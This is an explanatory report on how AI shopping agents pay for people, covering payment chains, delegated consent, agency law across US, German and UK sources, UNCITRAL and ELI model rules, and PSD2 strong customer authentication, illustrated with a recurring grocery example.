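# Authentication and delegated authority when software agents make payments for people

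## Who does what when software pays for a person

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in several steps without a person directing each one. A shopping agent can search for products, fill a basket, pick a payment method and start the payment. Retailers and banks call this agentic commerce. In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person or firm with the power to act for another, called the principal, and to bind them. The ability to fill in a checkout form does not settle whether software can be an agent in this legal sense.

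The payer is the person whose money the agent spends, and the agent provider is the company that supplies the agent, such as OpenAI or Meta. The mandate is the payer's instruction that lets the agent pay within stated limits. Authentication is the check that someone is who they say they are, while authorisation is the payer's consent to a payment. A thief who has watched someone type a PIN may pass authentication, but only the account holder can authorise the payment.

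### An ordinary payment

Ana lives in an EU country and buys her groceries online. To pay, she enters her card number on the shop's checkout page. The shop (the merchant) sends the number and the amount to its processor, the firm that handles card payments for it. The processor passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to Ana's bank, the issuer of her card. The issuer checks her balance or credit line and looks for signs of fraud. In the EU it usually also has to check that Ana herself is paying, for instance with a prompt in her banking app that she confirms by fingerprint. EU law calls this strong customer authentication (SCA). The issuer then approves or declines the payment. Once the shop receives the issuer approval, it can pack the order. The money moves later, from the issuer through the network and the processor to the shop, and the firms along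 the way keep their fees.

A bank transfer starts with Ana ordering her own bank to send a sum to the shop's account. Her bank authenticates her and debits her account, and the money reaches the shop's bank through a clearing system, with no card network involved. To spare customers from copying account numbers at checkout, some shops use a payment initiation service, a regulated firm that, with Ana's consent, sends her bank the transfer order with the payee and amount filled in. Ana still confirms the order with her bank, and the firm never holds her money. Her bank, the shop's processor and the payment initiation service are all payment service providers (PSPs).

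An agent can take Ana's place at the start of either chain. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives the example of a user who wants a holiday in Argentina below a set price, paid for with whichever card earns the most rewards. The agent compares offers, watches prices and handles the checkout. It may pay by card or by starting a transfer from the user's account.

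Merchants see different things depending on how an agent reaches the checkout. Some agents use a commerce protocol, a shared technical format through which the shop hands over its checkout directly. Others use the shop's ordinary web pages, clicking and filling in forms as a customer would, and these look much like the bots that the shop's security software is meant to block. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, covers agent orders across the shops Forter serves. Ordinary pages carried 15% of those orders in the week of 7 September 2026 and 80% in the week of 23 November, after Meta had launched Muse, a popular agent that shops this way.

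### Four questions

Merchants used to need an answer to one question: is this person who they claim to be, and is the card theirs? Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, written for Nordic merchants, argues that "who placed this order?" now has three answers: which agent it is, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to do this. The lawyers behind Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) press on the last point. They expect disputes over whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and over whether anyone can prove it. It helps to give that its own place, which makes four questions:

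1. Who is the payer? The issuer or bank settles this by authentication.
2. Who or what is the agent? Someone has to tie the request to a particular agent from a particular provider, working for a particular user.
3. Did the payer consent? This takes an instruction from the payer and some record of it.
4. Was this payment within the consent? Someone has to compare the payee, amount, date and goods with the instruction.

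A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose Ana has allowed orders up to 80 euros, and her own agent, correctly identified and acting on her real instruction, places an order for 95. The first three answers are fine, but the payment exceeds her limit. If an impostor's program instead uses her stolen card details to buy a 60-euro basket at her usual shop, the payment is within every limit she set, but she had no part in it. Behaviour alone is also a poor guide. Freshfields points out that many fraud systems raise an alert when payment requests come in quick succession, a pattern that a legitimate agent can produce in seconds.

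### Three degrees of delegation

How hard the four questions are depends on how much the person delegates. At the least, the agent only fills the basket and the person pays. This is an ordinary payment, and the issuer doesn't need to know that software chose the goods. *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a 2026 report from the Payments Association, a British industry body, defines agentic commerce as starting when the software carries out the transaction under delegated authority, so it excludes this arrangement.

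The next degree has the agent do everything up to the payment and the person approve the finished basket. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, works like this, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) makes a security check for every purchase one of its selling points. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported. (Some press coverage described the wallet as paying within limits that the customer sets. That was not how it worked at launch.)

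Approvals differ in how much of the purchase they cover. Vellum's *Key Concepts* describes an assistant that pays through Link, the consumer wallet of the payments company Stripe. The assistant drafts a request that gives the merchant, the amount, a plain-language description of the purchase and the reason for it. The user has ten minutes to approve or decline, and Link issues a card for that amount only after the user approves. Muse uses the same wallet, and according to Stripe, its users approve the transaction total in the chat. A user who sees only a total, or a description that the agent wrote, has agreed more clearly to the amount than to the goods.

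In the furthest degree of delegation, the agent pays while the person is absent. The person consents before the basket exists, perhaps weeks before, so nobody can compare the two when consent is given. Freshfields mentions pre-funded "AI wallets" that let an agent spend a capped budget without approval for each payment. For the big consumer agents, this is still a plan. In June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the two companies intended to let users set spending caps and merchant restrictions, so that agents could eventually buy without a manual checkout each time. Five months later, when OpenAI launched its wallet, it still expected such delegation to come "eventually", according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

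### Signatures and tokens

Nearly every scheme for agent payments uses two techniques, digital signatures and passkeys. A digital signature lets a stranger check who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer's device holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign, the device runs the message and the private key through a formula and attaches the result. Anyone with the public key can test whether the result fits the message. If somebody changes an 80 to an 800, the test fails, and without the private key nobody can in practice produce a result that passes. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or computer will use only after its owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. A signature alone does not establish whether the signer understood what she was signing, or whose key it is, which requires a trustworthy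 register or certificate. An agent may carry a flawless signed credential, but if the chain of authority behind it starts with a shell company, Birch observes, the result is "a well-signed statement about nobody". Mastercard and Google have built signatures into a format for agent purchases. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents this format as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised.

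A payment token is a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions. The token goes to the shop, the card network or wallet matches it to the real card, and the issuer charges the account as usual. The conditions may limit it to one merchant, one amount or one use, so a thief who copies it can do little with it. Tokens came into use well before shopping agents. Visa (2026) puts their share of its transactions in central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa at 26% in 2023 and 70% in 2026. They suit agents because the agent can pay without holding the card details. In ChatGPT Wallet the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), so a shop can take it through its existing checkout. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes giving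 the agent either a one-time card or a token for shops that accept agent payments directly. A token can enforce a limit of 80 euros at one shop, but someone must also check the basket to ensure the money is spent on groceries.

### Ana's groceries

Ana now gives an assistant a standing instruction to restock the groceries every week for three months from two named shops, spending at most 80 euros an order and 300 euros a month. She does not want to approve each basket, so the assistant pays in her absence. In a survey for the payment processor Worldpay, cited by The Payments Association, shoppers in seven countries were most open to agents making routine purchases like these, under 100 dollars, though 68% of the British shoppers wanted full control over what an agent buys.

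Ana's limits need interpreting. Four orders at the full 80 euros come to 320, so the fourth would exceed the monthly ceiling. Someone has to keep a running total across both shops, since neither sees what Ana spends at the other. The meaning of "a month" also affects the total. If she starts on 15 January and orders every seven days, the three months hold thirteen orders. The limits allow up to 1,000 euros in all if counted by calendar month, but 900 if counted from the 15th of each month. Ana must also decide whether the delivery fee is part of the 80 euros, whether wine is a grocery, and what the agent may substitute when the usual coffee is out of stock. Her single sentence also combines two permissions that Stripe's *Agentic payments for marketplaces* keeps separate in its design for a smart fridge that does a household's shopping. In that design, one set of rules governs what the agent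 may buy, and another governs when it may use the household's money.

Each shop has to allow agents, and Steele notes that some retailers ban them. Current authentication rules rely on a human being able to enter a PIN or answer a prompt, so Ana's issuer has to know how to treat a payment that she isn't there to confirm. She needs a way to stop the agent, and she and the firms involved need to know who bears the loss if it orders the wrong thing. Somebody also has to keep a record, which Osborne Clarke says should cover who gave consent, what the mandate included, which limits applied, whether a fresh authentication took place, and exactly what the agent did.

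### What is live and what is a pilot

The best-known live services are American, and a person approves every purchase. ChatGPT Wallet is open only to US subscribers of the Pro plan with a US-issued card. Muse, which launched in September 2026, offers Link payments to US consumers. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. He said that more than a quarter of its users shopped with it and that their average purchase was over 200 dollars.

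Forter recorded 197 times as many orders from AI agents between 26 and 30 November 2026 as in the previous year's peak season, a multiple that mostly reflects how few there were before. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a Bain analysis that puts AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic. It also reports a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

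Europe is still mostly at the pilot stage. Santander and Mastercard completed an agent payment early in the year, which Payment Expert (2026) described as a pilot, with extended testing to follow. *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026) reports that by June Mastercard had enabled all its European issuers for agent payments at network level, but that the transactions some three dozen banks had completed were controlled ones on Mastercard's own site, Priceless.com. In July, Visa (2026) announced live purchases at independent merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers, with cards from more than 30 issuers and a cardholder's passkey used for every payment. The chief executive of lastminute.com still described this as a pilot and spoke of "early days".

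In November, IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) reported that Visa was extending its test programme from about 40 European banks to merchants and their processors. More than 85 companies were taking part, and Visa planned to open the programme more widely during 2027. Merchants in Britain are unsure whether agents are buying from them. The Payments Association surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, of whom 27 were certain that agents had already bought from them and 31 suspected it. Yet the association found no meaningful volume of agent payments in the UK through any of the card networks' schemes or the new web protocols. Ana's position is no easier, because none of the four merchants that Visa named in July is a supermarket.

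## Giving the agent legal authority

If Ana asked her neighbour Jonas to do her shopping for three months on the terms she gave her assistant, the law of agency would settle most of the problems that could arise. It governs how a principal gives someone else the power to make contracts that bind her. The EU has not harmonised these rules, so they vary by country, but three texts show the main variants. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises American court-made law. No legislature enacted it, but US judges often follow it. Germany's rules are in sections 164 to 181 of its civil code, which the government website Gesetze im Internet publishes in English as the *German Civil Code* (2002). The UK's *Powers of Attorney Act 1971* covers one formal way of giving authority, the power of attorney.

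### How one person binds another

Under the Restatement, agency begins when the principal shows that she wants another person to act for her and under her control, and that person agrees. The legal agent can then make contracts for her without becoming a party to them. Under section 164 of the German Civil Code, a declaration that he makes in her name and within his power "takes effect directly in favour of and against the principal" (LawEuro's translation, *German Civil Code (BGB)*, 2021). If Jonas orders 60 euros' worth of groceries in Ana's name, the shop has a contract with Ana and cannot demand the money from Jonas.

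Jonas's power to act for Ana depends first on his actual authority, which covers whatever he reasonably believes, when he acts, that she wants him to do, based on what she has told or shown him. This includes authority to do things she never mentioned, which lawyers call implied authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant had authority to choose the most expensive service only if it was reasonable to believe the boss would want it. Jonas faces a similar choice when the shop runs out of Ana's usual coffee. He may buy a similar coffee, but probably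 not champagne.

The shop cannot know what Ana told Jonas, but apparent authority protects it. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did. The legal agent's own assurances do not count. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, describes two cases with opposite outcomes. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company had told its representative to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the takings of each recital. He hired them on ordinary, unconditional terms, and the company had to honour those because no singer would have guessed at a restriction unheard of in the trade. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man bought scrap railcars with a cheque for 115,757 dollars that bounced, and the seller sued the company whose email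 domain he had used. The seller lost because a company email address does not show that its holder may buy railcars for the company.

If Ana gives Jonas her card and her shop login but tells only him about the 80-euro limit, her case is closer to Edison than to Recovery Express. The shop has no reason to doubt a 95-euro order, so she would have to pay for it. German law can reach the same result through a document. If a principal gives her legal agent a letter of authority and he shows it to the shop, section 172 binds her to its terms until she gets the letter back or has it declared void.

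Jonas still owes Ana a duty to respect the ceiling. The Restatement requires a legal agent to stay within his actual authority and follow lawful instructions, so Ana could claim her loss from him. If Jonas had neither actual nor apparent authority, Ana owes the shop nothing and the shop can pursue Jonas. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* explains that, in US law, a person who contracts for someone else vouches for his own authority unless he gives notice that he is not doing so. Section 179 of the German code lets the shop choose between performance and damages from a legal agent who knew that he had no power.

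Ana can also approve the order afterwards, which is called ratification. DeMott writes in *Ratification* that this binds the principal as if the legal agent had had actual authority all along. Ham notes that conduct can be enough, so if Ana unpacks the 95-euro delivery and eats it, she has probably ratified the order. In German law, Section 177 leaves the contract in suspense until the principal decides. If the shop asks her to decide, two weeks of silence count as a refusal.

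Appointing an agent usually requires no paperwork, so Ana could appoint Jonas aloud. The Restatement requires a signed record of his authority only where another law demands one, and section 167 of the German code does not require the authority to take the same form as the transaction. A British power of attorney is more formal. Under the 1971 Act, the person giving the power must execute a deed, which for an individual means signing before a witness. The holder, called an attorney whether or not he is a lawyer, then has a document that strangers can check. The Act accepts certified copies as proof, and its schedule contains a one-sentence form that covers anything the giver can lawfully do through an attorney. A neighbour can do someone's shopping without a deed, but a bank will want a formal document before it lets him use that person's account.

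### Why software cannot be a legal agent

These rules all require a second person to act as agent. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines "person" to cover individuals, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties. A comment on the section excludes computer programs, treating them as instruments of the people who use them. DeMott groups them with typewriters and fax machines. If a program malfunctions, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty equipment, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction. Powell expects truly autonomous systems to test this definition but describes it as the current legal position.

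Humans can easily qualify as agents. DeMott points out that a minor can bind an adult principal to a deal that the minor could not make for himself. Software does not qualify because agency law places duties on the agent. If Jonas spends 95 euros, he may have to make good the difference, whereas a program has no money and cannot owe any. A program also cannot agree to act under Ana's control, as the definition requires, and to establish its actual authority, a court would have to decide what counts as a program's reasonable belief. Ratification raises the same difficulty. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a ruling that a company could not ratify the act of someone who was not its legal agent.

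Some scholars would nevertheless give capable programs the status of legal agents. A principal can often disown what a legal agent does beyond the agent's authority, and they would give users the same protection against a program that strayed. The shop would then bear the loss, because it would have no contract with Ana and nobody else to sue, unless the law also made the agent provider liable.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised the opposite worry in a July 2026 speech reported in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). If an agent is only a tool and its principal is liable for everything it does, nobody needs to argue about the limits of its authority, but principals may have to constrain their agents in ways that hold back innovation. Desai and Riedl would keep agency law for humans and treat it as a list of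 problems for software engineers to solve. Jonas can ignore an instruction, but a payment interface can refuse any payment above 80 euros. Desai and Riedl found one part of agency law with no counterpart in computer science's theory of agents, the duties of loyalty a legal agent owes the principal.

That leaves three ways to fit Ana's assistant into existing law. The software may be her tool, the agent provider may be her legal agent, or the software may be a messenger. These lead to different results for two wrong orders. In the first order, the agent misreads a recipe and buys thirty kilos of flour for 45 euros, which is within all her limits. In the second, it places a sensible grocery order for 95 euros.

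### If the software is Ana's tool

Both orders are then Ana's own, and she owes the shop for both. No second person is acting for her, so no one can exceed their authority, and the 80-euro ceiling is only a setting on her own equipment.

American legislation takes this view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, is in force in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats the acts of a person's programs as that person's own. One of its examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when stocks run low, which is roughly what Ana has set up.

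Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with a seller's program if the program gave her no chance to correct it, she reports it promptly, and she has not used the goods. An error by the buyer's own program does not qualify. It falls under the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer when the seller had no reason to notice the error. UETA's drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to reconsider the rules if such programs arrived.

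A Canadian tribunal applied the same principle to a business in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl retell. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The result seems fair for an airline, which can test its chatbot and spread the cost of errors over many customers. Ana can do neither. To get her money back, she must rely on her contract with the agent provider.

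### If the agent provider is her legal agent

A company is a person in law, so the agent provider could take Jonas's place, with the software as its tool. In that case, the provider had no actual authority to order thirty kilos of flour, because it could not reasonably have believed that Ana wanted that much, even though the order broke none of her limits. Ana probably still has to pay the shop under apparent authority, because the order came through an account she had opened and a card she had supplied. The same holds for the 95 euros if the shop could not see the ceiling. Ana would still be bound if the provider ordered in its own name, because under the Restatement a hidden principal cannot rely on restrictions that the shop had no reason to expect.

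The shop's position therefore hardly changes, but Ana's improves because someone owed her a duty to follow her instructions and can compensate her for breaching it. She is also owed duties of loyalty. A legal agent may not take a benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business without the principal's informed consent, so a provider that earned commission for steering Ana towards one brand of coffee would have to tell her the facts and get her agreement.

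Providers have good reason to resist this role, and they can argue that they don't meet the definition of agency, which requires the legal agent to agree to act for the principal and under her control. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), one of DeMott's examples, a sponsor had paid a website operator $8,000 but was not his principal, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what he published. An agent provider can likewise say that it sold Ana access to a program and never agreed to shop for her. Terms of service that disclaim agency help the provider but don't settle the matter, because courts also look at what the parties actually agreed to do. Ana has partial control, since she can change her instructions at any time but has no say in how the provider trains or updates the model that interprets them.

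### If the software is a messenger

German law separates the legal agent from the messenger (*Bote*). Schuster's *The principles of German civil law* explains that a legal agent forms and declares his own will, which counts as the principal's, while a messenger only passes on someone else's decision. A messenger can be equipment rather than a person, since section 120 of the German Civil Code applies to a declaration that "a person or facility" has transmitted wrongly.

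This is the least harsh of the three for Ana. A garbled message binds her at first, but she may cancel the contract if she would not have made the declaration as it arrived. She must cancel without undue delay once she discovers the error, and section 122 requires her to compensate the shop for losses from relying on the order, such as the cost of packing and delivering the flour.

Software can act as a messenger only if the user gives it a specific message to deliver. If Ana had approved a basket with three kilos of flour, as she would in ChatGPT Wallet, and the software had sent an order for thirty, section 120 would fit well. But her standing instruction names no flour, quantity or price. The software composes the order itself, so there is no original to compare it with. Her decision that the software should order whatever it works out she needs reached the shop intact. German law generally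 treats such an order as the user's own declaration, and an error in the reasoning behind a declaration is usually no ground for cancelling it. When the payer is absent, the software is therefore a tool rather than a messenger.

### Unexpected orders in the model laws

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for states to enact. It covers both programs that follow fixed rules and programs whose output cannot be predicted. Under article 7 of UNCITRAL (2025), the parties can agree how to attribute a program's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the program to perform it, and an unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny that attribution. Under the accompanying guide, the test is who has the strongest link to the action, and the factors include who deployed the program, controlled its settings and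 benefited. Ana started the assistant, set the limits and receives the groceries, so the orders are almost certainly hers, even if she did not know about a particular one.

Under Article 8, an optional provision, the other party may not rely on a program's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers surprising results from programs that work as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders.

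Ana may meet the condition about her own expectations in the case of the flour, but the condition about the shop's knowledge is harder to meet. An order of three hundred kilos for a private flat ought to make any shop suspicious, whereas thirty might be for a keen baker. For the 95-euro order, it depends on what the shop can see. The shop has no warning of a ceiling that exists only in Ana's chat with her assistant. But if the agent shows the shop a readable mandate with an 80-euro limit, the shop should know that she did not expect the order, and it can no longer reasonably believe that the agent had authority to place it. The mandate therefore helps Ana under both article 8 and the older doctrine of apparent authority. It also gives shops a motive not to read mandates, although a court may hold them to what they should have read.

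UNCITRAL does not cover the relationship between the user and the company that supplies the program. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European legislators, addressed that relationship for consumers in model rules it adopted in April 2025. The rules have no legal force unless legislators take them up. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) presents the rules, which cover AI applications that consumers use to make contracts. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), they deal with both the contract through which a consumer obtains an assistant and the contracts that the assistant then makes. An earlier ELI report from the project, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, proposed as a guiding principle that the program's actions should count as the consumer's, which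 is the same starting point as UNCITRAL and UETA. The European project adds duties on whoever supplies Ana's assistant.

Two of the project's reporters are now working with UNCITRAL to draft model contract terms for businesses. The May text of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

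### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Under Article 8, as under the general law of mistake, the outcome depends on what the other side knew. That test is awkward to apply when the other side is also a program, such as when Ana's agent orders from a shop's automated checkout. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the price data its platform relied on. Without usable prices, B2C2's program fell back on a preset figure and offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether at ten bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's platform was closing out the positions of indebted customers at the time and bought at that price on their behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the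 buyers had traded under a mistake, which can undo a contract if the other side knew of it.

Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the court examined what B2C2's programmer, a Mr Boonen, knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had set out to exploit this. It considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed, a longer period than the trial judge had used, and found no such knowledge. It also held, as Asia Law Network explains, that the buyers' mistake was about how the platform worked, which would not have been enough in any case. The majority upheld the ruling that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades,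 with one judge dissenting, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

The reasoning depends on B2C2's program being deterministic. The same inputs always gave the same output, so whoever wrote the rules had in effect decided every trade in advance. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks what happens to this approach when a program is not deterministic. Suppose a shop lists saffron at 60 cents instead of 6 euros, and Ana's agent buys fifty packets while she is asleep. Nobody at the agent provider wrote a rule about saffron. The agent may have logged that the price looked like an error, but under *Quoine* the log entry counts as someone's knowledge only if a person read it. UNCITRAL delegates considered a rule telling judges to look at how a system was designed and the circumstances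 in which its user put it into operation. They left it out, and UNCITRAL's guide leaves the question to the courts.

### Authority towards the bank

Whether Ana is bound to the shop is a separate question from whether she authorised the payment. UETA excludes most American law on payment systems. In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her own PSP, which for a card is the issuer. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* concludes that permission Ana gives to a shop or an agent provider may therefore not be enough. Her order for flour could create a valid contract with the shop even though, as far as her bank is concerned, she never authorised the payment.

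American card law ties the two questions more closely together, because it treats use of a card as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an employee of a New York property firm obtained cards on the accounts of the firm and its president without their knowledge and charged more than 300,000 dollars to them. American Express sent itemised statements every month. The federal appeals court held that the cardholders had done nothing to give her apparent authority at first, but that failing to examine the statements could create it for later charges.

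The ruling fits the case of a payer who stops checking what her agent buys. A single 95-euro order would not give the agent apparent authority under *Minskoff*, but three months of such orders on statements that Ana never opened might. *Regulation and Compliance* (2026), an unsigned survey of payment rules, goes further than the judgment and suggests that apparent authority could cover anything the user should have known the agent might do. The judgment was based on charges that the cardholders could have seen on paper. The refund rules on each side of the Atlantic then determine how much of a wrong payment the payer bears.

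Banks have long let one person operate another's account without requiring the customer to share a PIN. In Britain, a bank that receives a power of attorney typically inspects the document or a certified copy. A lasting power of attorney, which continues after its giver loses mental capacity, must also be on a public register before anyone can use it, and the Law Society (2022) directs solicitors to the official search service. The bank then checks the attorney's identity much as it would a new customer's, records the attorney on the account and usually provides a separate card and login. For temporary help, many banks have a simpler form, the third-party mandate, in which a customer names someone who may use the account.

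Much of this could carry over to software. If Ana registered the assistant with her issuer, she would be giving her consent to the firm that has to agree to its form. If the assistant had its own credential, she would not have to share hers. Ashurst notes that card contracts commonly forbid sharing credentials and that doing so can leave a customer without a refund. The issuer's records would also show which purchases the assistant had made, and Ana could block it without replacing her own card.

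An agent's identity is harder to check than Jonas's, because a provider can replace the model behind an assistant overnight under the same name. A bank could instead register the provider, a company it can identify and sue, but the provider would have to accept the role, which it has reason to refuse. Banks also do not normally check whether an attorney's purchases are what the customer wanted. They confirm that he holds the power and rely on his personal liability for the rest. An agent has no such liability, so before giving it a card, a bank would have to make sure that the person asking was Ana and then build her limits into the card.

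## Authenticating the payer under PSD2

An issuer that gives an assistant its own card has to know that Ana, not an impostor, asked for it, and it needs the same assurance when she pays. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), requires this check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which the European Banking Authority (EBA) drafted, sets the technical standards. The EU has agreed on a successor law, the Payment Services Regulation, but PSD2 still applies for now. Osborne Clarke finds no special regime in PSD2 for payments by agents.

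### When the check is due

Under Article 97, a payment service provider must apply strong customer authentication when the payer accesses her payment account online, when she initiates an electronic payment, and when she uses a remote channel to do anything else that carries a risk of fraud. The last case includes setting up a standing permission, even if no money moves at the time.

Strong customer authentication requires at least two elements from three categories: knowledge (something only the user knows, such as a PIN), possession (something only the user has, such as a phone) and inherence (something the user is, such as a fingerprint). The elements must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one is no closer to obtaining the other. This is hard to achieve when the user shops and confirms on the same phone, because one piece of malware might reach both elements. Article 9 therefore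 requires the payment service provider to run the authentication software in a separate secure environment and to check that nobody has altered the device.

If both elements pass, the result is an authentication code. Ana may never see it, since it can be a digital signature that her phone creates and sends in the background. The PSP may accept each code only once, and nobody should be able to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the PSP must block further tries, at least temporarily.

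### One amount and one payee

For remote payments, PSD2 adds dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of the standards, the PSP shows the payer the amount and the payee, and generates a code specific to both. The PSP then checks the returned code against the amount and payee the payer agreed to, and any change to either invalidates the code. Without this rule, a criminal who had broken into Ana's session could wait for her to confirm a 60-euro grocery order and use her code for a 6,000-euro transfer to himself.

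The same rule makes it hard for her assistant to pay. When Ana gives her instruction in January, there is no basket or total, and it hasn't been decided which of the two shops will get each week's order. Her bank therefore has no amount or payee to display or link to a code. Once the agent has assembled a basket for 63.40 euros, the amount and payee are known, but Ana is asleep and can't authenticate the payment.

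The standards allow some flexibility about the amount. Online grocers often don't know the final price until they have weighed items such as apples. The European Commission explains in the recitals that SCA should then be specific to the maximum the payer has consented to. Ana could therefore authenticate 80 euros for one order and pay 74. But the payee must still be fixed and the code still works only once, so she cannot use her 80-euro ceiling as the authenticated amount for thirteen orders.

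A second provision covers batches of remote payments to one or several payees. When a payer consents to a batch, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees she specified. Ana's month of payments to two shops does not fit this provision well, because a batch total is the sum of payments already drawn up, as when a firm pays twenty invoices at once, and her 300 euros is a ceiling. If the agent spends 287 euros, the amount no longer matches the code, and the provision has no wording about a maximum.

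Article 64 lets a payer consent to a series of payments, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) concludes that a payment contract can generally provide for this when an AI agent makes the payments. Ana's bank could therefore accept her January instruction as consent to every order within her limits. It would still have to apply SCA to each payment unless an exemption applies or she does not initiate the payment.

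Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether strong customer authentication (SCA) would authenticate the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority when an agent makes a payment. Under the wording of PSD2, it authenticates the consumer's identity, because each element must be something only the user knows, has or is. An agent can sign with its own secret key, which may show the bank which agent is calling but doesn't show that the consumer is present.

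### Ana approves every order

The simplest lawful route is for Ana to confirm each purchase. Her banking app shows the shop's name and the amount, 63.40 euros. She touches the fingerprint reader, and the issuer gets a code for that payment only. If the shop's price changes before the request goes through, she gets a new prompt.

Asking Ana to authenticate each payment works for any shop and any amount, and it needs no new legal theory. But it defeats the purpose of her instruction, since she would face up to thirteen prompts in three months and each order would wait until she answered. The standards require the bank to make her aware of the amount and the payee, but not the goods, so thirty kilos of flour for 45 euros would look like an ordinary week's shopping. To catch the error, she would have to check the basket elsewhere before confirming, and she may well stop checking after ten sensible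 baskets.

### The exemptions

Articles 10 to 18 of the standards list cases in which a PSP may skip SCA, and four of them could plausibly cover groceries. All four apply where the *payer* initiates the payment, so Ana's issuer can use them only if it treats the agent's order as hers. The exemptions are optional for the PSP, so Ana cannot insist on one, and an issuer wary of agents can prompt her to authenticate every time. An exemption removes only the authentication check, so the payment still needs Ana's consent.

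**Trusted beneficiaries (Article 13).** Ana can ask her issuer to put both shops on a list of trusted payees. She passes SCA when she creates or changes the list, and after that the issuer may let payments to those shops through without it. Article 13 sets no maximum amount, no limit on the number of payments and no expiry date. This exemption suits her best, provided her issuer offers such a list. However, the list can't include her 80-euro ceiling, so an order for 95 or 950 euros also qualifies. It also doesn't distinguish her agent from a thief who uses her card details at the same supermarket and has the wine sent to another address. The issuer has to catch such fraud through the monitoring that Article 2 requires even for exempt payments of this kind.

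Under the exemption for recurring payments (Article 14), the payer passes SCA when she sets up a series, changes it or makes the first payment, and the PSP may skip it for the rest. Every payment in the series must have the same amount and payee. Ana's baskets vary from week to week and between two shops, so the exemption doesn't cover them. It would cover a fixed vegetable box ordered for 25 euros every Thursday from one farm, but an agent would have little to do there, because any change to the price would amend the series and require SCA again.

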